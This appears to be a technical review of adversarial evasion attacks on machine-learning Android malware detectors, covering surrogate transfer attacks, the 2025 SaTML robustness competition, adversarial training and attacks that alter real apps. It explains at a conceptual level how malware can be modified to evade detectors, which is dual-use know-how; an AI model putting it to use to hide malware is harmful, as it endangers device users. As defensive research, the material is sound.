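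The blind attack is a fairer comparison, since it used a surrogate against every model. It left the SVM with 12% and the network with 23%, a modest difference. This comparison is still uneven, because the SVM had selected the apps and the network may not have detected all of them before the attack.

The network's results were also erratic. Its detection rate rose again as the blind attacker changed more features, and this attacker did more damage than one who knew the feature set but not the training data. The surrogates evidently ranked features only roughly as the network did, so an attacker with a better ranking could have done more harm.

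### How much malware did the forest detect?

Before any attack, the forest's accuracy on the Drebin data was 95.7%, the same as a detector would get by labeling every app benign. According to a footnote, this was because the forest detected only 4% of the malware. Training it on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps raised the detection rate to 50%.

Forest detection rates of 50% and 4% are both inconsistent with a lowest detection rate of 78% on the 1,010 apps that the SVM detected. The SVM detected 92% of the malware, so the test data contained about 1,100 malicious apps. A forest that detects half of them would catch about 550, or at most 54% of the 1,010. At 4%, it would catch about 44.

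The reported rates may count only apps that the forest detected before the attack, or Abaid and colleagues may have attacked a better forest than the footnote describes. It is unclear from the text which is true. If they attacked the 4% forest, its resilience is of little use, because the SVM still caught about 120 apps under the blind attack, almost three times as many as that forest would catch with no attack.

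Ranking features is also a problem because a random forest has no positive or negative weight for each one. The usual importance score measures how much a feature helps separate the classes, but not which class it indicates. Abaid and colleagues don't explain how they ranked a forest's features, although they had ruled out attacking the network directly for a similar reason. This may be why a forest was such a poor surrogate. When the blind attacker prepared an attack on one forest, it barely affected another. The 78% came from AdaBoost, which trains simple classifiers in sequence and gives more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong.

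Abaid and colleagues acknowledged that non-linear models might not be more resilient in other settings. They advised developers to build several versions of a detector, simulate attacks on all of them and keep the most resilient. This is sensible as long as the attacks suit each model.

### Why attacks transfer

The success of an attack through a surrogate depends on both models. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what matters about each. For a malicious app, they define the target's loss as ℓ = −f(x), so the loss rises as the malware score falls. If the attacker makes a small change δ, the loss rises by about

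Δℓ ≈ δ · ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the app's features. The attacker doesn't know this gradient and instead chooses the δ that most increases the surrogate's loss, ℓ̂. If ε limits the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the best choice points in the direction of ∇ℓ̂. Substituting it gives

Δℓ ≈ ε × S × R

S = ‖∇ℓ‖

R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖)

S is the size of the target's gradient, and a larger S means that any attack can do more damage. R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It is 1 if they point the same way, which makes the surrogate as useful to the attacker as the target, and 0 if they are at right angles.

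R is only a guide to how well an attack transfers, because an attacker who adds features to an app is limited by the number of features, not by the Euclidean length of the change. Suppose that adding features A, B and C would lower the target's score by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while the surrogate's gradient predicts 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. An attacker who can add two features would pick B and C and lower the target's score by 0.6. With the target's own gradient, the attacker would pick A and B and lower it by 1.4. R is 0.61 here, but the transferred attack lowers the score by only 43% as much as the attack that uses the target's gradient.

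The size of the gradient depends on the model's complexity, meaning how closely it can fit its training data. Regularization reduces complexity by penalizing large weights, which usually makes the gradient smaller. S can only be compared between models trained with the same algorithm, so a larger S for an SVM than for a network doesn't show that the SVM is easier to evade.

Complexity also affects the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues measure how much its loss at a given point varies when they retrain it on different samples of apps:

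V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²

E is the average over the training samples. If V is large, the surrogate's weak points are partly due to chance in its training sample, and the target is unlikely to share them. The theory therefore predicts that simpler targets are harder to evade and that attacks prepared on simpler surrogates transfer better. It treats the loss as linear over the whole change, which is exact for a linear score but only approximate for a network whose units switch on and off. It doesn't cover random forest targets, because a forest has no gradient.

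### Linear, kernel, neural and forest models on the Drebin data

Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,000 malicious apps, with detectors that used 5,000 of Drebin's features. They trained each kind of model with weaker and stronger regularization. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 200 units, like DeepDrebin. Every detector had a false positive rate of 0.5%. The attacker could only add features, up to 30 per app.

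They also tested a non-linear SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores an app by its similarity to the training apps:

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here αᵢ is the weight of training app i, and yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for benign apps. Because each feature is 0 or 1, ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the number of features in which the two apps differ. With the γ they used, 0.01, two apps that differ in 10 features have a similarity of 0.90, and two that differ in 100 have a similarity of 0.37.

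The table shows the share of malware that each detector missed. The first six rows cover white-box attacks. The last two show results for the most successful attack prepared on a surrogate model trained on separate apps.

| Detector | No attack | 5 additions | 10 additions | 30 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak regularization | 13% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear SVM, strong regularization | 12% | 27% | 56% | 95% |
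| RBF SVM, weak regularization | 5% | 49% | 73% | 91% |
| RBF SVM, strong regularization | 8% | 17% | 34% | 75% |
| Neural network, no regularization | 5% | 57% | 83% | 100% |
| Neural network, regularized | 11% | 35% | 65% | 97% |
| Neural network, no regularization, via surrogate | 5% | 27% | 60% | 92% |
| Random forest, weak regularization, via surrogate | 5% | 7% | 8% | 15% |

Within each kind of model, stronger regularization made evasion harder, as the theory predicts. Demontis and colleagues also conclude that non-linear models are generally more robust than linear ones. This is true of the weakly regularized models, but the strongly regularized linear SVM missed less malware under attack than either network, at all three numbers of additions. Without an attack, however, it missed 12% of the malware, compared with 5% for the unregularized network. The results favour the RBF SVM, a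 non-linear model that did better than both, rather than neural networks.

They also show that an attack using a surrogate can understate a network's weakness. The strongly regularized logistic regression had an alignment of 0.50 with the unregularized network, and 30 additions chosen with it hid 92% of the malware. A weakly regularized ridge regression, a linear model fitted by squared error, had an alignment of only 0.11, and 30 additions chosen with it hid 9%, not much more than the network missed with no attack. The network would have seemed safe if tested only with the ridge surrogate, yet it missed all the malware when the attacker used its own gradient. Abaid and colleagues' 23% therefore can't be used to predict how their network would do against a white-box attack.

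At five additions, alignment correlated at 0.69 with the success of a transferred attack relative to a white-box one, across all pairs of models with gradients. Simpler surrogates generally produced more effective attacks. With stronger regularization, the average share of malware missed by the targets after 30 additions rose from 43% to 62% for linear SVM surrogates, but only from 58% to 62% for neural ones. Training the surrogates on a fifth of the data changed these averages by no more than five percentage points, so keeping most of a detector's training data secret gives little protection.

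### The forest's advantage

The random forest did well in this experiment and also caught 95% of the malware before any attack, so the 4% detection rate that Abaid and colleagues report does not reflect a general weakness of forests on Drebin's features. They probably used the standard threshold of half the votes, which few malicious apps reach when malware is rare in the training data.

Demontis and colleagues attribute the forest's resistance to the small number of changes. Each tree tests only some of the features, so a few additions are unlikely to affect every tree. The same team found that forests easily misclassified images of handwritten digits when an attack slightly changed nearly every pixel. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output. A feature that can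 only be 0 or 1 can't cross a threshold through such a small change.

But all the surrogates were models with gradients, and no attack used the forest's own trees, so the 15% measures resistance to attacks prepared on other kinds of model. In the 2026 benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, attacks on a random forest succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting, while attacks on Drebin always succeeded. Forests have kept some advantage over linear detectors, but the early results greatly overstated their robustness.

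### Similar explanations and even ones

Melis, Maiorca and colleagues, in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018), had expected attacks to transfer easily even to forests. They calculated the relevance of each feature in an app as

rₖ = xₖ × ∂f/∂xₖ

and scaled the values so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. On average, a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a random forest gave high relevance to much the same features. The researchers concluded that similar changes would evade all three, and that transfer depends more on the training data than on the algorithm.

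Since a forest has no gradient, they had trained an RBF SVM to imitate its classifications and explained the SVM instead. The two agreed on more than 99% of apps, but only about 4% of the apps were malicious, so a model that labeled every app benign would have agreed with the forest on roughly 96%. Using an RBF SVM as a stand-in may also have made the forest look more like the other two models. The forest resisted transferred attacks in the experiment by Demontis and colleagues, which suggests that similar explanations don't guarantee similar weaknesses.

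All three models concentrated relevance on a few features, and the researchers suggested that spreading it out would make evasion harder. This extends the argument for even weights in a linear model to models without fixed weights. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested it with two measures of evenness. The simpler one is

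E = (1/m) × (|r₁| + … + |rₘ|) / max |rₖ|

where m is the number of relevance values considered. E is 1 if all m values are equal in size and 1/m if only one of them isn't zero. Four features with relevances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an evenness of 0.36.

They trained a linear SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression and an RBF SVM on the Drebin data and about 130,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. For 1,000 malicious apps, they measured robustness as the average of e^(−loss) over attacks with different numbers of added features. An app that keeps a high malware score under attack has a low loss and therefore high robustness.

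For each detector, they then calculated the correlation between evenness and robustness across apps. When they computed relevances with integrated gradients, which follows the score from an empty app to the real one, and used the other measure of evenness, the correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.89 on the Drebin data and from 0.18 to 0.88 on the newer apps. The plain gradient, which omits the factor xₖ, was useless. In a linear model it is the same for every app, so its evenness can't vary, and for the RBF SVM the correlation was 0.04 on one dataset and −0.78 on the other.

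These correlations show which apps are harder to hide from a given detector, not which detector is harder to evade. Some of the connection may also come from the apps' initial scores. An app with many incriminating features tends to have more even relevances, but it also starts with a higher score, which takes more additions to bring down.

Two of their examples show why it is hard to compare evenness across different apps and detectors. A FakeInstaller app had an evenness of 66% under Sec-SVM, and a malicious app from another family, Plankton, had 26% under the RBF SVM, yet each took 31 additions to hide. Comparing detectors on the same app worked better. The Plankton app's evenness was higher under Sec-SVM, at 53%, and hiding it took more additions, 39.

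Evading Sec-SVM took more than 20 additions on average, and it was particularly robust compared with the other four detectors. In the 2025 competition, Sec-SVM again did better than Drebin but still missed most malware under attack. Melis and colleagues included no neural network or random forest, so their results don't show whether evenly spread explanations would identify a robust model of either type.

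### A different ranking on different features

The forest's advantage over a linear model depends on the features as well as the attack. MaMaDroid, a 2017 detector, groups API calls into families and records how often calls from one family lead to each other family. Its features are proportions between 0 and 1, more like pixel values than Drebin's zeros and ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked four versions of it in *Android HIV*. One used a random forest, one used an SVM, and two used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare an app with either the most similar training app or the three most similar.

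Every surrogate was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. One attack adapted Grosse and colleagues' gradient method, raising the most influential features step by step. The other searched for the smallest overall change that would fool the surrogate. A well-informed attacker had the training data and could query the detector, while the other attacker knew only which features the detector used. The table shows the share of malware that each version missed.

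| Target | No attack | Step by step, features only | Smallest change, features only | Step by step, well informed | Smallest change, well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 62% | 56% | 89% | 99% |
| SVM | 6% | 75% | 10% | 96% | 99% |
| One nearest neighbour | 8% | 61% | 15% | 85% | 76% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 11% | 58% | 14% | 86% | 83% |

When the attacker knew only the features, the forest was somewhat harder to evade than the SVM with one method and far easier with the other. This fits the explanation from the digit experiments, since a small change in a proportion can cross a tree's threshold. The forest was still harder to evade in one respect, because the well-informed step-by-step attack added an average of 23 calls per app against it and only 2 against the SVM.

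Chen and colleagues used the neural network only to prepare attacks, so the table doesn't compare it with the classical models. They compared a network with Drebin's linear SVM in a separate test of how attack transfer depends on which features the attacker can change. When the attacker could change 1,450 permission features, 97.7% of the malware evaded the network and 74% evaded the SVM. With only the 104 permissions that Android defines, 91% evaded the network and 9% evaded the SVM.

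The attacker used the network's gradient to choose the changes, which favoured the linear model and made it look much safer than the network in the last pair of figures. Abaid and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but they had used linear models to attack their network, which favoured the network.

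## The 2025 robustness competition and adversarial training

In the early comparisons, which model looked safer often depended on the choice of surrogate. A 2025 competition avoided this problem by running the same attack directly against every detector. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organized it for the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Two of the organizers, Demontis and Biggio, had worked on Sec-SVM, the linear detector with evenly spread weights. The competition had separate tracks for attacks on feature vectors, attacks on the apps themselves, and temporal drift.

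DeepTrust, a combination of neural networks by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, won the feature-space track by a wide margin. A plain neural network did no better than Sec-SVM, so DeepTrust's lead comes from how its designers trained and combined the networks.

### One attack for every detector

The training set had 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. The feature-space track tested detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Detectors had to use all or some of the 1,461,078 Drebin features in the training set. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that an app in this collection counts as malware if at least ten VirusTotal scanners detect it. This high threshold probably leaves out some of the malware that is harder to detect.

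A detector could flag at most 50 (1%) of the benign test apps. The attacker knew which features the detectors used and could ask for an app's malware score as often as it liked, but couldn't see their internals. It could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features per app, and the detector with the highest detection rate at 100 changes won.

The attack uses a genetic algorithm to search for a list of features to add to or remove from a malicious app. For some types of feature, the rules allow only additions. The first candidate lists draw on features found in benign apps. In each round, the algorithm applies every list to the app's feature vector and gets a score from the detector. Lists with lower scores are more likely to survive. The survivors swap some entries, and a few entries change at random. The algorithm stops when the detector classifies the app as benign or after a fixed number of rounds.

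This method needs no gradient, so it works on tree ensembles as well as on networks. But it doesn't always find the best changes, even for a linear detector, where sorting the weights would find them. The detection rates it produces are therefore upper limits on what a detector would achieve against a better search with the same number of changes.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Malware detected, no attack | 25 changes | 100 changes |
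|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| Plain network | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Drebin and Sec-SVM were the organizers' baselines. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran XGBoost, the random forest and the plain network themselves, outside the competition.

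The tree ensembles did badly. XGBoost detected 917 malicious apps before the attack and two after 25 changes. The attack also hid 90% of the malware that the random forest had detected, although a random forest had seemed robust when Demontis and colleagues attacked it through surrogates. The two experiments used different apps and features, so they aren't directly comparable, but an attack that can query the forest itself is a harder test.

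### What the results show about networks

The plain network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and no defence against attacks. The network, the forest and Drebin all flagged about 0.4% of benign apps, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Of the three, the network detected the most malware under attack. Sec-SVM did about as well, with a difference of four malicious apps at 25 changes and three at 100.

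C-PCT is also a feed-forward network, but with 25 changes it detected less than a third as much malware as the plain network. It had detected less before the attack, and the attack also hid a larger share of what it had detected (92%, compared with 80% for the plain network). Two networks using the same features can evidently differ more under attack than a network and a linear model do.

C-PCT was designed for a different problem. When developers update a detector, the new version may miss malware that the old one caught, even if its overall accuracy rises. Ghiani and colleagues found that updates caused this for as much as 3% to 6% of malware. Their method trains a network on successive periods of data and adds a penalty for each app:

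λ (α + βc) × ½ ‖f(x) − f_old(x)‖²

Here f(x) and f_old(x) are the outputs of the new and old networks, and λ, α and β are constants. The value of c is 1 if the old network classified the app correctly and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is largest for changing a correct output. The penalty cut the number of correct classifications lost by up to half. It does not make the network more resistant to attacks, and keeping the network close to an older version might preserve that version's weaknesses. However, no experiment isolates why C-PCT did so much worse than the plain network.

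DeepTrust's lead is large, but the table probably overstates it. DeepTrust flagged 49 benign apps, one below the limit, while Sec-SVM flagged 22 and XGBoost six. Lower thresholds would have let the other detectors catch more malware before and after the attack.

### Training against the worst case

Grosse and colleagues had tried adversarial training with a single extra batch of attacked apps. Later researchers made the attack part of every training step. In the form given in *PAD*, training looks for the network weights θ that solve

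minimize the average of L(θ, x, y) + β max L(θ, x′, malicious)

L is the loss, x is an app's feature vector and y is its label. The maximum is over all vectors x′ that an attacker could make from x, and β sets the weight given to the attacked version. The second term applies only to malicious apps, since an attacker has no reason to make a benign app look malicious.

Suppose a malicious app has a score s of 2.0, and the worst permitted changes lower it to −0.2. The usual loss, log(1 + e^−s), is 0.13 for the original app and 0.80 for the attacked version, and it is 4.6 times as steep at the lower score. If β is 1, the app therefore affects the network's weights mainly through its attacked version, and training reduces the influence of the features that the attack used.

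If training could find the true maximum and make it small enough, no permitted change to a training app would let it evade the detector. But there are about 10¹²⁹ ways to choose 25 of the competition's 1.46 million features, so training has to use an ordinary attack and treat its result as the worst case. The network may then withstand that attack but fail against a better one.

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, tried to get closer to the worst case by running four gradient attacks on each malicious app and training on the result with the highest loss. In their tests with 10,000 of Drebin's features, Grosse and colleagues' attack, run for up to 100 steps, reduced an ordinary network's detection rate to 0%, while the hardened network still detected 92%. But the hardened network flagged 3.7% of benign apps, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary one, and a similar false positive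 rate in the competition would have disqualified it.

Li and Li also combined several hardened networks into an ensemble by taking a weighted sum of their outputs. In another version, they trained most of the networks against different attacks. The table shows how much malware each detector caught when the attacker applied the mixture of attacks up to five times, each time starting from the previous result.

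| Detector | Drebin data | Apps from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 23% |
| One hardened network | 65% | 30% |
| Hardened ensemble | 38% | 60% |
| Hardened ensemble with varied members | 53% | 73% |

The ensembles helped on the newer apps and hurt on the older ones. Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members are already robust, but under this attack it helped on the dataset where the single hardened network was weaker.

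They also looked at which features mattered most to the varied ensemble. Eighteen of the top 20 helped it recognize benign apps. A Google advertising component ranked fifth, though it reveals little about whether an app is malicious. They suggest that hardened networks make more use of such weak features, which would explain both their robustness and their lower accuracy without an attack. Sec-SVM similarly gives up some accuracy for robustness by limiting its largest weights.

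*PAD* (2023) adds a second network to detect manipulated feature vectors and trains both networks against attacks that must evade both. On the Drebin data, the pair caught at least 88% of the malware under every gradient attack, but only 74% when the attacker imitated benign apps and could choose the best of 30 attempts. The false positive rate rose from 0.45% to 2.36%.

### Adapting the method to zeros and ones

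Because app features are either 0 or 1, Li and Li allowed fractions during the search and then moved to the nearest permitted vector.

How an attack rounds these fractions can decide whether it works. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested three rounding methods with an attack designed for images. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded every time with their own method, but no more than 49% of the time with the two earlier ones. A poor rounding method can therefore make a vulnerable network look robust.

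Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues avoid fractional changes. They adapted a fast version of adversarial training for images, which uses each batch of apps several times in a row. Each use has four steps:

1. Apply the current changes to the apps in the batch and update the network's weights.
2. Choose up to k permitted features, either at random or by the steepest gradient.
3. Move the change to each chosen feature one step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping it at −1, 0 or 1.
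4. If there are now more than k changes, undo the excess at random.

After using a batch m times, training moves on to the next one and starts from the changes it already has. It makes m times fewer passes through the data, so the total number of weight updates stays about the same. As written, the algorithm changes benign apps too, unlike the formula above. This could help limit false positives, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues didn't test that separately.

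DeepTrust also uses softened labels. Instead of 1 for malware and 0 for benign apps, the network learns to predict

(1 − λ)y + λp

where p is the probability of malware given by a random forest. If λ is 0.5 and the forest gives a malicious app a probability of 60%, the network's target is 0.8. This resembles the distillation that Grosse and colleagues tried, but with a forest supplying part of the label.

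Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues measured the effect of each technique on networks with the same layers and starting weights as the plain network. The second column shows the correlation between each network's raw output and the plain network's on apps set aside for validation.

| Training | Correlation with plain network | Benign apps flagged | No attack | 25 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
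| Plain | 1 | 0.38% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Softened labels, λ = 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.46% | 77.4% | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| Softened labels, λ = 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.78% | 79.3% | 16.4% | 6.6% |
| Adversarial, k = 75 | 0.82 | 1.06% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, k = 100 | 0.87 | 1.56% | 84.2% | 37.7% | 9.6% |

Adversarial training at least doubled the detection rate at 25 changes and almost doubled it at 100. Softened labels helped much less. However, both adversarially trained networks flagged more benign apps than the competition allowed. They also detected more malware when there was no attack, so they were more likely to flag apps in general. A comparison at equal false positive rates would show how much of the improvement comes from robustness.

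Choosing features by the steepest gradient gave the highest robustness. But training was too aggressive when m was 10 and k was 75 or 100, and detection without an attack fell below 50%. The effect of these settings evidently varies between designs. DeepTrust's stronger network also uses m = 10 and k = 100 but still detects 80%, perhaps because it has different layers and softened labels.

### DeepTrust's cascade

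DeepTrust contains two networks with identical layers of 256, 32 and 256 units. The designers trained the first with strong adversarial training and softened labels, and the second with weaker adversarial training and ordinary labels. A third model, an anomaly detector, learned from the second network's representation of benign apps. If f₁ and f₂ are the two networks' scores, DeepTrust calculates its own score as follows:

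- If f₁ is at least 0.78, the score is f₁.
- Otherwise, if f₂ is at least 0.5 or the anomaly detector's output is at least 0.5, the score is f₂.
- Otherwise, the score is f₁ again.

DeepTrust classifies an app as malware if its final score is at least 0.5. In effect, it flags every app with f₁ of at least 0.78 or f₂ of at least 0.5. It also flags apps with f₁ between 0.5 and 0.78, unless the anomaly detector makes it use f₂ instead. An attacker therefore has to get past both networks.

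An ensemble that averages the scores is easier to evade than DeepTrust. If f₁ is 0.2 and f₂ is 0.7, the average is 0.45 and the ensemble classifies the app as benign, but DeepTrust flags it because of f₂.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| Second network alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
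| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

At 25 changes, the first network alone did slightly better than DeepTrust, though it flagged too many benign apps to qualify. At 50 and 100 changes, the cascade detected more malware than either network alone.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the networks represent apps. If two networks represent apps similarly, changes that evade one will probably evade the other. Their evidence comes from the networks in the training experiments, not from the two in DeepTrust. The correlation of 0.82 is the lowest they found. In two-dimensional plots of the last hidden layer, the adversarially trained networks looked less like the plain one than the networks trained with softened labels did.

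The correlation compares the networks' outputs, so it is only indirect evidence about their representations. Networks with different hidden layers can give similar outputs, and it is also unclear whether a lower correlation makes the same changes less likely to fool both. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure diversity directly and suggest doing so in future work.

To test whether diversity helps, they combined each network with the plain one in a simpler cascade without the anomaly detector. They report that the most dissimilar pair, whose correlation was 0.82, was the most robust at 25 changes, detecting 40.1% of the malware. But two rows of their results can't be right as printed. With the thresholds they give, this cascade flags an app whenever either network's score is at least 0.5, so it must flag at least as many apps as each network alone and no more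 than the two networks' totals combined.

The cascade with the k = 100 network reportedly detected 82.2% of the malware, less than the 84.2% that network detected alone. The cascade with the k = 75 network reportedly flagged 83 benign apps, although its two members flagged 53 and 19. Both contradictions disappear if the two rows are swapped. The best result would then belong to the pair with a correlation of 0.87. From the highest correlation to the lowest, the cascades would add 2.9, 5.8, 2.4 and 5.8 percentage points to detection at 25 changes, and these gains would have no clear relationship to diversity.

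Even then, every cascade did better under attack than its more robust member, while every averaged ensemble did worse. The averaged ensembles flagged only about 0.4% to 0.5% of benign apps, so part of this difference again comes from how readily each detector flags apps.

### The missing test

The cascade may also have disrupted the search used by the competition's attack. Suppose one altered vector has f₁ = 0.80 and f₂ = 0.95, and another has f₁ = 0.60 and f₂ = 0.90. The second is closer to evading both networks, but DeepTrust scores it 0.90 and the first 0.80. A search that prefers lower scores will keep the first and tend to discard the second. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues present this disruption as an advantage of the design.

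It is an advantage against this attacker, but it doesn't mean successful changes are rare. An attacker who knows both networks could evaluate them separately and wouldn't be misled. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report no attack designed for the cascade. They chose the adversarial training settings partly by how well the networks withstood the competition's own attack on validation apps, but tuned XGBoost and the random forest only for F1 without an attack. The 19.9% at 100 changes therefore measures DeepTrust's resistance to a known attack, and a better-informed attacker might reduce it much further.

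Experiments in *PAD* show how much such a test can matter. One detector, built without adversarial training, combined an ordinary network with a second network for spotting manipulated vectors. On the Drebin data, it handled 96.6% of the malware correctly when a mixture of gradient attacks ignored the second network. When the attack took both networks into account, the rate fell to 0.1%.

Adversarial training made *PAD*'s own detector much harder to evade. Its designers tested it against attacks that took both networks into account, and on a dataset with apps from 2011 to 2018, it handled at least 83% of the malware correctly under 15 gradient attacks. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi later built a stronger white-box attack specifically for binary features. It succeeded against the detector 36% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 90% with up to 50 and 95% with no limit. With no limit, it also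 succeeded 97% of the time against a network hardened with Li and Li's mixture of attacks. DeepTrust has not yet passed even the kind of test that *PAD*'s designers ran.

### Altered apps and temporal drift

In the problem-space track, the attacker changed the apps themselves and could see only the scores the detector gave them. Another genetic algorithm selected changes that had already been checked to make sure the app could still be built, and it could alter at most 100 features. DeepTrust wasn't an official entrant in this track, but its designers tested it under the same conditions.

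| Detector | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 11.7% |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 3.8% |

The attack hid only eight of the 979 malicious apps that DeepTrust had detected. In the feature-space track, 100 changes had hidden 730. DeepTrust may be robust to the kinds of change available here, but the misleading scores could also have stalled the search. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a later study of such attacks, argues that earlier attacks on whole apps either added too many unintended features or could alter only a few component types. Such limits can make a detector look very robust.

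C-PCT came second here, well ahead of Sec-SVM, although Sec-SVM had clearly beaten it in the feature-space track. A ranking under one attack is evidently a poor predictor of the ranking under another, even when both attacks use the same features and similar search methods.

The drift track used no attack and tested detectors on four sets of 25,000 apps each, ordered by date from 2020 to 2022. Detectors were scored by the area under the curve of F1 over time, which is close to the average of the four F1 scores. Drebin came first with 0.793, followed by DeepTrust with 0.782 and Sec-SVM with 0.771. C-PCT came last with 0.616, though its method is meant for detectors that keep receiving new training data. A linear detector designed to limit the weights of features unstable over time scored 0.760, less than Drebin, which has no such limit.

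## Attacks limited to changes a working app can carry

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks on feature vectors. How well they carry over to real apps depends on which changes can be made without breaking the app and what else those changes affect.

### Why a vector can't simply become an app

An attacker who knows which pixels to change in an image can change exactly those pixels. With an app, the attacker may know which features to add, but each one has to come from something in the manifest or the code, and that usually needs other things to work. A call to a function, for example, needs valid inputs and the classes on which it depends. These may have features of their own, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If z is the app, x its feature vector and T the changes made to the app, the vector of the altered app is

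φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

δ contains the changes the attacker wanted, and η contains the side effects. The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can raise the malware score as well as lower it.

Suppose a linear detector gives one feature a weight of −0.9 and another −0.5. An attacker who edits the feature vector directly lowers the score more by adding the first. But if the code containing that feature also needs a permission with a weight of +0.6, the score falls by only 0.3. If the code for the second feature also adds another feature with a weight of −0.2, the score falls by 0.7. Sorting features by weight, which gives the exact answer for edited vectors, would put these two code changes in the wrong order. The same code can also have different side effects in different apps, so Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate all the side effects in advance.

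They prove that if no permitted change to a vector evades a detector, then no permitted change to the app does either, because every altered app has a vector. This supports testing only on vectors, provided that the permitted changes include everything a real alteration could do to the vector, including side effects. A limit of 20 or 25 features, as in many of the earlier experiments, doesn't meet that requirement.

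The converse, that a successful attack on a vector guarantees a successful attack on the app, needs the much stronger assumption that the attacker can change every feature separately, with no side effects. That is realistic for pixels but not for apps, so an evasive vector shows only that an evasive app might exist.

### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack on real apps to state four things:

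- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can change. Many attacks add code but never remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** which behaviour must stay the same. No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so researchers choose a set of tests and accept an altered app that passes them.
- **Plausibility:** what makes the altered app look genuine to a person who inspects it.
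- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which clean-up steps the changes must survive, such as the removal of unused code before classification. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in the extended version of the paper, call this condition "absent artifacts".

The attack that Grosse and colleagues used on DeepDrebin is good at preserving an app's semantics, because adding a line to the manifest doesn't change the code. It is weak against preprocessing, because a defender could detect and ignore permissions that an app requests but never uses.

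In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues would require only two of the four conditions, that the changes be feasible and that they preserve behaviour. They point out that no machine-learning malware detector yet removes unused code in this way, and that doing so reliably is hard. They also argue against requiring plausibility, because an attacker has to fool the detector, not a human analyst, and nobody has checked with analysts whether the supposedly plausible apps look plausible.

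The plausibility claim is indeed untested, but the preprocessing condition is still useful to a defender because it shows which attacks a simple filter might stop. Plausibility also matters more for detectors that use active learning, since a person inspects some of the apps.

### Evading Drebin and Sec-SVM with altered apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% malicious. They trained Drebin and Sec-SVM on a random two-thirds of the apps. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin detected 5,330 and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and added code from benign apps to the malicious ones, leaving the original code in place.

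Every app that the software managed to alter evaded the detector, but the reported success rate of 100% leaves out the apps it failed to alter. When the attacker only had to get just past the threshold, the software successfully altered 89.5% of the apps detected by Drebin and 80.4% of those detected by Sec-SVM. When the attacker aimed for a score well inside the benign range, these figures fell to 85% and 73.3%. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool rather than to a limit of the attack. They may be right, but failures became more common as the attacker had to add more, which fits Demontis and colleagues' argument that large changes are harder to make in a real app.

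Evading Sec-SVM required changing an average of more than 50 of the detector's 10,000 features, more than twice the 20 changes that Grosse and colleagues allowed.

Pierazzi and colleagues compared overall statistics of apps altered to evade detection with those of benign apps, and the vast majority stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. Evading Sec-SVM changed more features than evading Drebin, but the resulting apps had similar statistics. They conclude that counting changed features overstates the protection Sec-SVM offers.

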